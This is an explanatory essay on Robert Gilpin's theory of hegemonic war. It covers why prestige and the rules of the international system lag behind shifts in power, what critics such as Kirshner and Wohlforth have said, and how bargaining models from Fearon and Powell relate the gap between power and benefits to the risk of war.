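# Hegemonic War Theory and the Gap Between Power and Prestige

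## What hegemonic war theory claims

Hegemonic war theory is meant to explain the largest wars in history, which involve nearly every state of their time and decide which one will lead the others. According to the theory, these wars break out when the real distribution of power among states no longer matches the ranking, territory and rules set by the last great settlement.

The American political scientist Robert Gilpin gave the theory its modern form. He set out the full argument in *War and Change in World Politics* (Gilpin, 1981) and condensed it in *The Theory of Hegemonic War* (Gilpin, 1988), where he credited the core idea to Thucydides. The Athenian historian had attributed the Peloponnesian War to the growth of Athenian power and the alarm it caused in Sparta. Gilpin offered the 1981 book as a set of generalisations from history. He thought many of them could become testable hypotheses,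 but left the testing for another volume.

### Order without a government

Gilpin defines an international system as a set of actors, mainly states, that deal with one another regularly under some form of control. Their dealings can range from occasional battles to dense trade. A state is an organisation that provides protection and welfare in return for revenue. Its interests are those of its ruling coalition, so "Britain wanted" is shorthand for the outcome of a bargain among powerful groups in Britain.

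Control is the contentious part. Scholars of international relations usually start from anarchy, by which they mean that no government stands above the states. Gilpin accepts the anarchy but denies that it leaves the system without order. The strongest states run it up to a point and in their own interest, though none has ever controlled one completely. Gilpin pairs the means of control among states with familiar institutions inside a country:

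| Inside a country | Among states | What it does among states |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Dominance of the great powers | Lets the strongest states set and enforce the terms on which others deal |
| Authority | Hierarchy of prestige | Gets weaker states to comply without a fight |
| Property rights | Division of territory | Allots resources and the rights that go with land |
| Law | Rules of the system | Regulates diplomacy, warfare and commerce |
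| Domestic economy | International economy | Settles who produces what and on what terms they trade |

Dominance rests on the distribution of power, which Gilpin defines narrowly as a state's military, economic and technological capabilities. Morale, leadership and circumstances also affect who gets their way, but he leaves them out of the definition and treats the psychological factors as closer to prestige. A single state may dominate, or two, or three or more that check one another through shifting alliances, so a hegemonic war can end with several states in charge.

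Prestige is a state's reputation for power, especially military power. It consists of what other states believe about its strength and its willingness to use it. Gilpin calls prestige, rather than power, the everyday currency of international relations. He takes the point from the British historian E. H. Carr, who observed that a state whose strength others recognise can usually achieve its aims without using it. States settle most disputes by negotiation because both sides already have a view of how a fight would go. They earn prestige chiefly by using power successfully, most surely by winning a war.

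Gilpin also likens prestige to authority, which makes the concept less clear. Weaker states may follow a leader because it provides shared benefits, such as security or a stable trading order, or because they share its religion or ideology. A state could in principle keep such followers while its power declined. Gilpin responds that these supports are usually weak or missing between states, and that the hierarchy ultimately rests on economic and military power. His argument needs the narrower sense of prestige, a reputation for strength, because such a reputation can be out of date, and prestige does tend to lag behind power.

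Territory gives states rights over scarce resources, roughly as property does for individuals. Gilpin therefore regards the redistribution of land after great wars as the main substance of international political change, at least until modern industry weakened the link between land and wealth. The rules of the system include customs as well as formal treaties. Some rules, such as protection for merchants, serve everyone, but the rules rest mainly on the power and interests of the dominant states. The peace settlements of Westphalia (1648), Utrecht (1713), Vienna (1815) and Versailles (1919) served as constitutions for the European states, fixing both borders and rules. A state can also enrich itself without conquest if it can shape the international economy through the terms of trade, the flow of capital and technology, or the monetary system.

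### The five assumptions

To explain why such an order changes, Gilpin borrows from economics. He treats states as if they weighed the costs and benefits of altering the system, while granting that real leaders do not decide in this way. His five assumptions, in plain words, are these:

1. A system is stable when no state expects to profit from trying to change it.
2. A state will try to change the system when it expects the benefits to exceed the costs.
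3. It will keep going, through territorial, political and economic expansion, until the next step would cost at least as much as it would bring in.
4. Once expansion has reached that limit, the cost of keeping things as they are tends to rise faster than the economic means to pay for it.
5. If the resulting mismatch goes unresolved, the system will change, and a new equilibrium will form that reflects the new distribution of power.

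In Gilpin's theory, states act on the benefits and costs they expect. Leaders calculate with poor information, and Gilpin thinks the actual costs of changing a system often exceed what anyone gains from it. Expected benefit also includes avoided losses, so the same rule can lead either a rising or a declining state to act. A rising state may want to change the system because it stands to gain, and a declining one because it stands to lose if present trends continue.

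The fourth assumption explains why dominant states decline. A dominant state has to pay for garrisons, fleets and allies. Its population gets used to consuming more, which leaves less for investment, and its techniques spread to other societies that can use them at lower cost. Eventually its commitments cost more than its revenue can cover. Gilpin presents this as a tendency with exceptions, citing imperial China and Venice as states that kept resources and burdens in balance for centuries.

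None of the five assumptions is about war. The fifth is only that an unresolved mismatch will change the system, which is nearly true by definition. Gilpin's claim about war is a separate, historical one. He allows that states can resolve a mismatch peacefully, but finds that war has been the principal means throughout history. The theory therefore combines two propositions, that a gap between power and the inherited order creates pressure for change, and that this pressure usually leads to a great war. Evidence for one does not automatically support the other.

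### From one settlement to the next

Gilpin's cycle has no natural starting point, so he begins at equilibrium, when the more powerful states are satisfied with the existing arrangements, or at least think that changing them would do them more harm than good. Quarrels and even limited wars continue, but they leave the basic order in place. His example is the order that the Congress of Vienna created after Napoleon's defeat. It survived many conflicts during the nineteenth century.

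Over time, political, economic and technological developments raise the capabilities of some states faster than those of others. Gilpin considers this uneven growth of power the most destabilising fact about any international system. In the nineteenth century, for example, industry spread from Britain to the Continent, and the unification of Germany in 1871 created a new great power in the middle of Europe.

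The international system falls into disequilibrium when the distribution of power has changed a great deal while prestige, territory, rules and the international economy have stayed roughly the same. A rising state can then press for change more easily, and new technology may have increased what it stands to gain. The dominant state needs more resources to defend the old order. Gilpin compares his account with that of Marx, in which the means of production develop faster than law and class relations until the strain ends in revolution. In Gilpin's account, the distribution of power changes faster than the hierarchy of prestige and the rules. He argues that the system would simply evolve if all its parts changed at the same rate.

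A crisis comes when small adjustments can no longer satisfy the rising state without affecting what other states regard as their vital interests. Gilpin thinks of it as a constitutional crisis, because the states disagree about who has authority and whose rights count. Countries have most often resolved such crises at home through civil war or revolution, and states usually resolve them with each other through hegemonic war. The peace that follows completes the cycle. The war's outcome makes the ranking of states clear again, and the victors redraw the map and write new rules. For a while, the new order also speeds up the growth of the states that made it.

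Gilpin rejects what he sees as the determinism of the Marxist version and says that nobody can predict whether a crisis will end in a return to equilibrium or in a new system. A great war also does not guarantee a working settlement. After 1918, no state took over Britain's role for twenty years, and in the 1988 article Gilpin blames the Treaty of Versailles for failing to reflect the new balance of power.

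### What makes a war hegemonic

Raymond Aron may have coined the term "hegemonic war." The French sociologist argued that the First World War's extent and stakes distinguished it more than its immediate causes or declared purposes did. The war affected every political unit within one system of states, he argued, and one side's victory was bound to bring hegemony, whether or not anyone consciously sought it. Gilpin builds on this, defining a hegemonic war as one that determines which state or states will be dominant and govern the system.

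The stakes are thus the leadership of the whole system, whatever quarrel started the war. They often include how societies are organised, because victors tend to remake the states they defeat, as the United States did when it democratised Japan and West Germany after 1945. The war is a direct contest between the dominant state or states and their challengers. It draws in all the other major states and most of the minor ones, often after they have already split into two rigid camps. The belligerents use almost unlimited means, restrained mainly by their technology, their resources and their fear of retaliation.

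Most wars do not fit this description, and the theory is not meant to explain them. Gilpin attributes ordinary wars to escalation, in which distrustful governments react to one another until they choose to fight or lose control of events. A hegemonic war also requires a system whose structure has already become unstable. This instability is a necessary cause but not a sufficient one, because some incident still has to start the war. The theory cannot be used to predict which incident will do so, when it will happen, or whether the rising or the declining state will strike first. Leaders seldom know what they are starting, and the eventual winner may be a third party that stayed out of the fight.

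The 1981 book lists these hegemonic wars: the Peloponnesian War, the Second Punic War between Rome and Carthage, the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648), the wars of Louis XIV (1667–1713), the wars of revolutionary and Napoleonic France (1792–1814), and the two world wars. The 1988 article names only three modern ones, which are the Thirty Years' War, the wars of the Revolution and Napoleon, and the First World War, with the Second as its continuation. It omits the wars of Louis XIV and describes the century and a half after 1648 as a period in which European wars tended to stay limited.

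This is a considerable revision for a theory with so few cases, and it also exposes a weakness in the definition. If a hegemonic war is one that settled who would govern the system, historians can apply the label with confidence only once they know the result. The list therefore leaves out any crisis in which power had shifted just as far but which ended in a small war or none. It can illustrate how a gap between power and prestige might lead to war, but not how often such gaps do.

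### Who governs, and what kind of actor exists

Gilpin distinguishes three kinds of international change, two of which have confusingly similar names. In *systemic change*, one state replaces another as the dominant power, and the distribution of power, the hierarchy of prestige and the rules of the system change too, though seldom all at once. *Systems change* is deeper and alters the kind of actor that makes up the system, as when the Greek city-states declined or the nation-state emerged from medieval Europe. *Interaction change* is the least fundamental and consists of routine shifts in alliances and trade that leave the hierarchy intact.

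How a change is classified depends on which group of states one considers. German unification was an interaction change in the politics of Europe as a whole, a systemic change in central Europe, and a systems change for the small German states that ceased to be independent actors. One war can also cause more than one kind of change. In Gilpin's account, the Thirty Years' War defeated the Habsburg bid to govern Europe as a universal empire and also made the nation-state the dominant form of political organisation. His theory is mainly about systemic change. He says much less about why one type of actor replaces another, and admits that he has no definitive answer.

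### Neighbouring theories

In the *Introduction* to a 2014 volume on Gilpin's book, Ikenberry explains how Gilpin differed from others in realism, the tradition that puts power at the centre of politics. Most realists, Kenneth Waltz above all, saw order as a by-product of states balancing against one another, whereas Gilpin argued that strong states build order and then rule through it.

Two other theories also focus on leading states. Power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski published in 1958, links the danger of war to a narrower moment than Gilpin does, when a dissatisfied rising state catches up with the dominant one, usually through industrial growth at home. George Modelski's *Long-Term Trends in World Politics* (2005) describes cycles of roughly a hundred years. Modelski places the next occurrence of the phase that produced earlier global wars between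 2026 and 2050, though he thought democracies might get through it without large-scale violence. Gilpin found Modelski's long cycles attractive but speculative, because nobody had identified a mechanism that would keep them regular.

Gilpin's own cycle has drawn a related criticism. According to Ikenberry, most contributors to the 2014 volume reject a rigid pattern of rise and decline because states, technologies and ideas evolve and do not return to where they began. Gilpin did not propose a timetable, but his theory depends on the claim that the fundamentals of international relations have stayed the same since Thucydides. He accepted that if world politics has fundamentally changed, his model and the history behind it will have to be discarded.

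## Why prestige lags behind power, and how the gap is said to end in war

### Hawtrey's argument

If two states both knew which of them would win a war, they would have little reason to fight it, because the weaker one could give way and get the same result without the suffering. The British economist Ralph Hawtrey made this point in 1952, and Gilpin quotes him at length and adopts his reasoning in *War and Change in World Politics*.

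Nobody can measure exactly how wealthy a country is, or how much of that wealth it could turn to war. Even a perfect count of its forces would leave out the quality of the troops, the skill of the leaders, the efficiency of the administration and luck. Estimates of strength therefore have a wide margin of error, and governments supplement them with guesses based on how other countries behave.

Governments watch whether other countries back down in disputes. A government knows its own hidden weaknesses better than outsiders do, so when it yields, others suspect that it has something to hide. The country then enters the next dispute with a poorer reputation, and if it gave up anything of substance, it is also materially weaker. Governments therefore dread losing prestige. Because prestige is ultimately a reputation for strength in war, only a war can remove serious doubts about it. Hawtrey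 concludes that a country will fight when it believes that its diplomatic standing does not match its real strength.

This argument depends on doubt about who is stronger now. Two governments could agree about that and still fight because one of them expected to be much weaker in ten years. The Spartan alarm that Thucydides described was largely about future weakness. Gilpin uses both ideas and switches between them without saying so, although they call for different remedies. Better information about the present balance should make a test of strength less necessary, but it would do little to calm a government that has correctly foreseen its own decline.

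### Why reputations and rules change slowly

Gilpin says that perceptions of prestige lag behind changes in capabilities. He does not gather the reasons in one place, but most of them can be pieced together from the book. A state's capabilities change all the time, through investment, population growth and the spread of techniques, but its reputation changes mainly when it uses them in ways others can see, above all by winning a great war. Because great wars are rare, a state can keep the prestige of an old victory for decades, while a neighbour that has industrialised in peacetime has yet to show how well it could use its industry in a war.

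The lag varies from country to country. Japan and West Germany regained much of their standing after 1945 through economic success, without winning any wars. Gilpin replies that this fits his definition of prestige, which rests on economic as well as military capabilities. He adds that both countries could have converted their wealth into arms, and that economic strength mattered so much only because the United States had built and was defending an open trading order. The example is consistent with his definition, but it still shows that governments can revise their view of a country without a war.

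Territory and rules lag for a different reason. Governments can quickly change their minds about a state's strength, but a border or treaty stays the same until someone agrees to change it or forces a change. The states with the most say over such changes usually benefit from the existing terms. Gilpin notes that the ruling elites of weaker states also often identify their interests with those of the dominant power, and that they generally prefer a familiar order to an uncertain one. Change also takes effort and resources, so states do little about small mismatches, and these can build up.

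Gilpin writes that the governance of a system begins to break down as perceptions catch up with the realities of power. This seems odd, because Hawtrey's reasoning suggests that states have less to fight about when they see the balance accurately. Gilpin's claim makes more sense if prestige and the rules lag behind power separately, and prestige catches up first. Other states can then see that the old leader has weakened, and its reputation no longer gets it what it wants, but the treaties still grant it the privileges of its stronger days. On this reading, the dangerous period starts when the gap between power and prestige is already closing but the gap between power and the rules is still large.

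### Ranked too low, ranked too high

A rising state sees a mismatch between power and rank as an opportunity, while the dominant state sees it as a growing burden. Gilpin treats these as two views of the same event, a redistribution of power.

That is accurate enough when there are only two states. With more, the two kinds of gap no longer match. Around 1900 Britain had more commitments than it could easily defend, and France, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United States had all become imperial powers that challenged it somewhere. Each had risen by a different amount and wanted different things. An observer who knew that Britain was overextended could not have told from that alone which of the five it would fight.

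Underrated and overrated states also have different motives. A rising state that others underrate has a grievance and can gain from a public test of strength. An overrated incumbent would rather avoid one, because its reputation still wins it things that its forces might not. Hawtrey's account of why countries fight therefore fits the underrated state much better. An overrated state needs a further reason to fight, such as the expectation that its remaining military lead will soon disappear. The claim that a gap between power and prestige causes war is therefore clearer when it specifies which kind of state has the gap.

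### What the dominant state can do

A dominant state in this position can find more resources or reduce its costs, and Gilpin discusses several ways of doing each. One way to reduce costs is preventive war, since a state that has crushed its challenger no longer has to pay to contain it.

| Option | How it could restore the balance | Gilpin's example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher taxes or tribute | Raises money for defence | The French monarchy's attempt to keep up with Britain; Athens's demands on its allies | Investment and living standards fall, and taxpayers or allies revolt |
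| Innovation and reform | Gets more from the same resources | Imperial China; mass conscription in revolutionary France | Vested interests and old habits block reform |
| Preventive war | Removes the challenger while the dominant state is still stronger | Sparta against Athens | Leaders lose control of the war they have started |
| Expansion | Provides frontiers that are cheaper to defend | The later conquests of Rome | New commitments drain the state further |
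| Withdrawal | Saves the cost of exposed positions | The eastern Roman Empire's retreat from the western provinces | Allies and rivals take it as a sign of weakness |
| New alliances | Trades concessions for help with the burden | Rome and the Goths; the United States and China in the 1970s | The ally costs too much, brings its own quarrels or changes sides |
| Concessions to the challenger | Satisfies its ambitions | Britain and the United States before the First World War | The challenger asks for more |

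Gilpin considers innovation the most satisfactory of these, but he thinks states seldom manage it. Reform gets harder as a society ages, because it means changing customs and values as well as institutions. Decline also makes people pessimistic, which discourages the experiments that might reverse the decline. Raising taxes works for a while, typically during a war. Governments that meet resistance to taxes turn to inflation or try to manipulate the terms of trade, which only delays the resistance.

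Retrenchment is the obvious alternative, but Gilpin explains how it can backfire. Allies who sense that their protector is weakening look for a better deal with the rising state. Rivals move in and sometimes come into conflict with each other, as Austria and Russia did over the lands that the retreating Ottoman Empire left behind. Governments know this and put off withdrawing, but they lose even more prestige if they wait until a threat or a defeat forces them out. Gilpin's main example of successful retrenchment is Britain before 1914, though Britain never reached a settlement with Germany.

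Preventive war looks attractive in Gilpin's book partly because the other options look so unpromising. If he underestimates how often reform or withdrawal succeeds, he overestimates the pressure to fight. He could easily make this error, because he illustrates each option with well-known cases and does not count how often states tried it and how often it worked.

### Why concessions come too late

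Concessions to the rising state would close the gap most directly. E. H. Carr defended this policy in *The Twenty Years' Crisis*, written on the eve of the Second World War. He thought peaceful change required two things. The challenger had to be able to put real pressure on the dominant states, which would otherwise have no incentive to give anything up. And the dominant states had a moral duty to make the larger concessions, because they had benefited most from the existing order.

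Gilpin uses Carr's reading of the 1930s to show how this goes wrong. The Treaty of Versailles had disarmed Germany, so at first Britain and France could ignore even the German demands Carr considered legitimate. By the time Germany had rearmed and could enforce its demands, the concessions it was offered no longer satisfied it. Germany took them as a sign of weakness and asked for more.

Gilpin sees the same difficulty in Thucydides. Pericles, the leading Athenian statesman, told the Athenians that if they gave in to Sparta over a minor decree, Sparta would conclude that it could frighten them and would immediately demand more. Athenian envoys had already told the Spartans that Athens could not give up part of its empire because it had made too many enemies, and any city that left would go over to Sparta.

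The dominant state has no reason to make concessions while a rising state is weak, and is afraid to make them once the rising state is strong. This follows fairly directly from Hawtrey's point about yielding. Others judge a government's strength partly by its concessions, and they read the most into them when they already suspect decline. A state that everyone still considered the strongest could give something away without harming its reputation. Statesmen would therefore do best to make concessions early, when nobody is forcing them to, but this is also when they find it hardest to persuade their own public.

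Gilpin thinks the difficulty can sometimes be overcome. Rivals have often agreed on spheres of influence or traded one claim for another. He finds peaceful change most feasible when it doesn't affect who leads the system, and he knew of no dominant power that had willingly given up leadership to avoid a war. He adds that people value other things more than peace, since otherwise they could always have it by refusing to defend themselves.

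### Three preconditions of hegemonic war

Many mismatches between power and rank do not lead to a hegemonic war. Gilpin names three further conditions that generally seem to precede one.

The first is that space closes in. While there is unclaimed land or a growing market, a state can gain without taking much from its rivals, and uneven growth does little harm. Carr attributed the relative peace of the nineteenth century to continuously expanding territories and markets. Once the great powers have divided up what is available, each can gain only at another's expense, and they clash more often. Gilpin points out that Marxists and realists agree on this. This reasoning suggests that the same gap is more dangerous in a crowded or stagnant system than in a growing one.

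Next, one or more great powers begin to fear that their position will worsen with time. Gilpin argues that their leaders see a choice between war now, while they still have the advantage, and war later, when they may have lost it. They aim to limit their losses. In the 1988 article, Gilpin describes a tipping point at which the Spartans began to ask when, rather than whether, to fight Athens. He reports that some historians think Athenian power had already peaked by then, but he thinks this hardly matters because the Spartans believed it was still growing.

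This relies heavily on beliefs that may be wrong. In the same article, Gilpin says that both the Peloponnesian War and the First World War began because each side thought it had to fight before it lost its advantage. Two rivals cannot both be losing ground to each other over the same period, so at least one must have been mistaken, or they were looking at different kinds of strength or different periods. If leaders often misjudge the trend, the actual distribution of power will be a poor guide to when they feel threatened.

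The last precondition is that events begin to escape human control. Gilpin quotes Tolstoy, who thought that the masses in motion, rather than leaders, determine what happens. This fits awkwardly with a theory that treats states as if they weighed costs and benefits. A loss of control is also hard to identify in advance, since historians usually diagnose it after seeing what followed. The 1988 article suggests a way to reconcile the two ideas. In it, Gilpin writes that states have often chosen war but have seldom, if ever, knowingly begun a hegemonic one. Leaders may therefore calculate sensibly about a limited war and find that in an unstable system it draws in everyone else. The theory would then explain why the war grew and leave the decision to start it to other accounts.

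### Who starts the war

The 1981 book contains support for two different answers. In its general argument, the rising state presses for change and the dominant state responds. In support, Gilpin cites the historian Shepard Clough, who found that in every case he had studied, less advanced societies with growing economies attacked more advanced ones in economic decline.

A few pages later, however, Gilpin calls preventive war the "first and most attractive response" to a society's decline, and says that statesmen who had to choose between declining and fighting have most often fought. The phrase opens a list of ways to cut costs, though, and Gilpin has already said that a dominant state prefers to find more resources. Even so, in this passage the declining state has a strong motive to attack first.

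Much of the disagreement disappears if one separates demanding a change from starting a war over it. A rising state usually opens the dispute because it is dissatisfied. The declining state has more reason to force a confrontation, because delay helps its rival. By the same reasoning, a rising state that expects to keep growing should be patient, and Hawtrey's underrated country, which fights to prove its strength, might do better to wait until nobody doubts it. Gilpin's claim that rising powers have always pressed their advantage is about their demands, and it leaves open how often they were the ones to attack.

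In the 1988 article Gilpin says that the theory need not concern itself with which side is responsible for a war, because historians seldom agree on when a war began or who committed the first hostile act. He applies this even to the Peloponnesian War. In 1981 he had written that Sparta started it to crush Athens while it still could. Seven years later he notes that most historians see the cause as the Megarian decree, an Athenian measure against a neighbouring city, but that one could just as easily regard the decree as a move in a war that Sparta and its allies had already begun.

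He may be right that the first shot is often impossible to identify. But the question is still worth pursuing, because the two mechanisms in his theory imply different attackers. Doubt about present strength is probably the more important cause if rising states usually attack, while fear of the future is more likely to be if declining states do. Evidence about who started past wars is one of the few ways to judge which cause matters more.

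### Reputation or authority

Gilpin uses prestige to mean both a reputation for strength and something like legitimate authority, and the two senses lead to different expectations about a declining state that others still obey. If they obey because they overestimate its strength, the order is fragile and one lost war could bring it down, but it may outlast the decline if they find the state's leadership useful or rightful. Because their behaviour would look the same in both cases, a theorist could count it as a dangerous gap or as evidence that there is no gap.

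Gilpin adds to the difficulty by quoting the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that an actor will get its way despite resistance. Elsewhere in the book, Gilpin uses "power" to mean capabilities. A state with large forces and poor leaders might be powerful in Gilpin's sense but not in Weber's. Gilpin's theory concerns the gap between capabilities and reputation, so his own definition suits it better.

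Scholars disagree about how much authority matters, which is partly a question of fact. In a review of Ikenberry's 2014 volume on Gilpin, the political scientist Nuno Monteiro summarizes David Lake's chapter as arguing that states will follow a leader they regard as legitimate without being forced to, and that over time they acquire a stake in its order. Lake therefore expects the American-led order to be robust even as new powers rise. Monteiro is not convinced, because the United States has been so much stronger than other states that they might have gone along with it whatever they thought of its right to lead. Evidence from a period of such overwhelming strength cannot show whether states followed because of the leader's legitimacy or its power. A better test would be whether they keep following after the leader has plainly weakened.

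Some critics think the looseness is present throughout Gilpin's work. Wohlforth has suggested that the study of international relations would have progressed further if it had built on Gilpin instead of Kenneth Waltz. Villa and Gaspar (2018), in *Notas sobre hegemonia, poder e guerra em Gilpin*, reply that Gilpin could not have provided that foundation. He drew on material causes, ideas and institutions as he needed them, and this seems to have kept him from developing a systematic set of concepts. They also think that hegemony, in the sense of material power, unifies his work. That is a further reason to read prestige narrowly when testing his theory of war.

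### Can the theory be wrong?

Gilpin concedes in the 1988 article that the theory makes no strictly falsifiable predictions. He compares it in this respect to the theory of evolution, but evolutionary biology makes many testable predictions. His account of Thucydides' method is more helpful. Thucydides took Greek medicine as his model, and Greek physicians explained a disease by describing its symptoms and its course from onset through crisis to recovery or death. Such a description can help someone recognise the disease, but it does not tell them what share of people with the early symptoms will recover. Similarly, the theory does not tell a government worried about a rising rival how likely it is to avoid war.

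The theory leaves open whether a crisis will end in war and, if it does, who will start the war and who will win, so no single case could contradict it.

In *Hegemonic decline and hegemonic war revisited* (2014), Wohlforth describes Gilpin's claim about power and stability as conditional but general. Read this way, the theory has consequences that researchers could check against a body of cases. Great wars should be more common when power and rank are far apart. Leaders on the eve of such wars should be worried about losing ground. Settlements that reflect the new distribution of power should last longer than those that ignore it.

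To check the first of these, researchers need a measure of rank that does not depend on power. Beaumont (2020), in a dissertation on status-seeking, warns that international status hierarchies are ambiguous and that people seldom agree on where states rank, even within a single policy area. If so, the size of any measured gap will depend partly on which measure researchers choose.

Kirshner (2014), in *Gilpin approaches War and Change*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the theory did make a prediction and the prediction failed. As he reads it, the book grew out of alarm in the late 1970s about American decline and the Soviet challenge. He finds its cautiously optimistic epilogue at odds with the earlier chapters, whose logic implied a hegemonic war that never came. Kirshner still admires the book and thinks it has lasted despite its structural framework.

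The failed expectation counts more clearly against Gilpin's judgement of the trend than against his theory. He thought that the Soviet Union was rising and the United States was declining, but the Soviet Union turned out to be the one in trouble. It is harder for a defender of the theory to explain why Soviet leaders did not fight to save their collapsing position, if preventive war is so attractive to a declining state. Nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation, but relying on them means accepting that the old mechanism no longer works in the same way between states that have them.

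### Is a clear mismatch worse than an unclear ranking?

Hawtrey's argument has an implication that Gilpin does not follow up. If doubt about strength leads to war, the size of the gap between power and rank may matter less than how visible it is. Suppose a rising state has overtaken the leader by so much that nobody doubts which is stronger. The inherited ranking is badly out of date, but the old leader knows it would lose a war and has good reason to give way. A much smaller shift that leaves the two states about equal could be more dangerous, because each can believe it would win.

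Wohlforth developed a version of this idea in 2009, drawing on research in psychology and sociology about how people compete for status. He argued that when the major powers have roughly equal capabilities, their ranking is ambiguous, which breeds dissatisfaction and clashes over the existing order. When one state is far ahead, there is less to dispute. He therefore expected peace among the great powers while one state dominated, and a greater risk of war if the world returned to two or more comparable powers, even if they had little of material value to fight over. Unlike Gilpin's theory, his version attributes conflict to ambiguous rank rather than to a mismatch between power and prestige, and it assumes that states care about their rank for its own sake as well as for what it brings them.

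The nineteenth century is a difficulty for this view. *Great power management and ambiguous order in nineteenth century international society* places a golden age of great power cooperation in a period when ideas about which states were great powers, and how many of them really mattered, were more fluid than standard accounts suggest. One period cannot refute a claim about probabilities, but this one shows that states can tolerate an unclear ranking for some time. Beaumont's point about measurement also applies, because if status rankings are nearly always ambiguous and great wars are rare, ambiguity alone is not enough to cause one.

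In a 2014 chapter, Wohlforth questions an earlier step in the theory, that leading states tend to decline. According to Monteiro's summary, he found no evidence that the burdens of leadership slow a dominant state's growth, or that other states increasingly benefit from its efforts without contributing. He also argued that a leading state can act to stop its techniques from spreading, and can often use its position to slow its decline. If he is right, large gaps should open less often and more slowly than Gilpin thought. His objection does not apply to what happens once a gap has opened.

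Kirshner revises the theory to be more pessimistic. By Monteiro's account, he thinks that Gilpin misjudges the psychology of success in his third assumption, which concerns when a rising state stops expanding. A great power near its peak has usually won many times in a row, and is almost certain to overreach. Declining states fail to foresee their decline or adapt to it. Their leaders disagree about how serious it is, and fear that any concession will bring further demands.

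These claims are about how states see themselves, whereas Hawtrey was mostly concerned with how they see each other. Together they make his problem worse, because a successful rising state overrates its strength, an old leading state overrates what it has left, and both can enter a dispute expecting to win. The same confidence would weaken the motive for preventive war, since a government that has not noticed its decline will not rush to fight before it is too late. Kirshner's dominant states are therefore more likely to end up in a war by refusing to concede than to plan one. Sparta, which in Gilpin's 1981 book struck while it still had the advantage, would be the exception.

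## When a gap leads to war in bargaining models

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. A rising state and a dominant one would therefore both be better off agreeing to roughly the division that a war would produce. If a gap between power and the inherited order leads to war, something must be stopping them from making this deal.

Political scientists usually start from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon argues that most standard explanations show why war might look attractive without showing why a settlement would not look better. His criticism applies to Gilpin's assumption about expected benefits and costs. Even a state that expects to gain from a war would do better if it got the same gains through a concession, without fighting.

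### The range of possible deals

Suppose the benefits of the existing order, such as territory, trade and privileges, add up to 1. The rising state, or riser, has a share q = 0.30, and the dominant state, or incumbent, has the remaining 0.70. If they fought, the riser would win with probability p = 0.55, and the winner would take everything. Each side would also lose 0.10 from fighting, on the same scale.

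The riser can expect 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45 from a war, which is more than the 0.30 it has. It is therefore dissatisfied and can credibly threaten to fight. The incumbent can expect 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 from a war, so it would rather let the riser have any share below 0.65 than fight. Both sides prefer a deal that gives the riser between 0.45 and 0.65 to a war, and Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

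The width of the range is the sum of the two costs, and its position depends on p. The present share q affects neither, so a deal remains possible however large the gap between p and q. The existing division becomes unacceptable only if the gap exceeds the riser's cost of fighting. If the riser already had 0.50, for example, it would gain nothing by going to war for more.

Fearon's argument holds only if each side has some true probability of winning, leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and the stake can be split finely enough to reach a settlement both sides prefer to war. He thinks these conditions usually hold, though he allows that Hitler may have been such a gambler.

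The symbols also help separate ideas that Gilpin tends to conflate. Power corresponds to p, and the inherited territory, rules and privileges correspond to q. Prestige, in the narrow sense of a reputation for strength, is what other states believe p to be. Two gaps are therefore possible, one between p and q and another between p and what the incumbent believes p to be.

### Does a larger gap make war more likely?

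If both sides knew everything in the example, the incumbent could offer 0.45 and the riser would have no reason to fight. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, studied the case where both sides know p but are unsure of each other's cost of fighting. In his model, two states take turns proposing a new division, and either can go to war when it receives an offer. The satisfied state has to guess how much to offer. A larger offer is more likely to prevent a war but leaves the satisfied state with less, so it usually accepts some risk of war.

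The dissatisfied state either accepts the first offer or attacks. It never haggles, because haggling would prolong the old division and suggest to the other side that the state was unwilling to fight.

Powell calculates the risk of war when each side's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. For gaps of up to one half, the probability of war is the gap between p and q minus the square of that gap. With q at 0.30 and p at 0.55, the probability is 0.25 − 0.0625, or about 19 per cent. This is an average over incumbents with different costs. An incumbent whose cost is below 0.5 offers nothing and accepts a one-in-four chance that the riser will attack. One with a higher cost makes a concession, and the risk it accepts falls towards zero as its cost approaches 1. If the riser already had a share of 0.50, the average probability would be less than 5 per cent. Most costs between 0 and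 1 are much higher than the 0.10 in the main example, so these figures only illustrate how the risk varies with the gap.

As Powell points out, this result resembles Gilpin's explanation of hegemonic war. It also conflicts with two older schools of thought, one holding that equal power keeps the peace and the other that a large imbalance does. In the model, either distribution of power is safe if the division of benefits matches it. Powell suggests that statistical studies may have disagreed about the effects of equal power because most did not control for the existing division of benefits.

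In the model, a large gap can lead to war even when both states can see it. They agree about p, but neither knows how much the other is willing to suffer. However, the risk of war stays at 25 per cent once the gap exceeds one half, because the incumbent increases its offer as the riser gets stronger.

The finding that there is no risk of war when power and benefits match holds under many assumptions about costs. The link between the gap and war is more sensitive to how the states bargain. In an earlier model by Fearon, one state takes what it wants, and the other must accept this or fight. A stronger state takes more, but the risk of war stays the same, and the old division does not matter because the seizure has already replaced it. Powell's model therefore suits treaties and formal privileges, which last until someone agrees to change them, better than an island that a navy could quickly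 occupy.

Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2022), in *A Theory of Power Wars*, also find that a mismatch between political and military power is a key cause of war. Political power determines what a side can get in peacetime, and military power determines what it can take by force. A war can change both, so a side that looks ahead may be more willing to fight than one that considers only the immediate gains. Herrera and colleagues also report correlations in interstate war data that are consistent with the theory.

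### An incumbent with an outdated view

Now suppose the incumbent has an outdated view of the riser and thinks p is 0.35. It estimates that the riser could expect only 0.25 from a war, which is less than the 0.30 it already has. The incumbent therefore concedes nothing, because it concludes that the riser must be bluffing. The riser knows it can expect 0.45 from a war, so it attacks.

A partly corrected view would not necessarily prevent war. An incumbent that was sure p was 0.45 would offer 0.35, and the riser would still do better by fighting. But the incumbent can avoid war without being right about who would win. Even if it thinks p is 0.35, it would rather let the riser have up to 0.45 than fight, which is just enough for the riser. The incumbent would only need to be convinced that the riser was willing to fight. If its estimate were below 0.35, no deal would satisfy both sides.

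Fearon shows that a riser often cannot convince the incumbent of its strength just by describing it, because a weak riser would say the same thing to get a better deal. To be believed, the riser has to do something that a weaker or less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising its army, and such actions can themselves lead to war. The riser may also lose some of its advantage by revealing its strengths.

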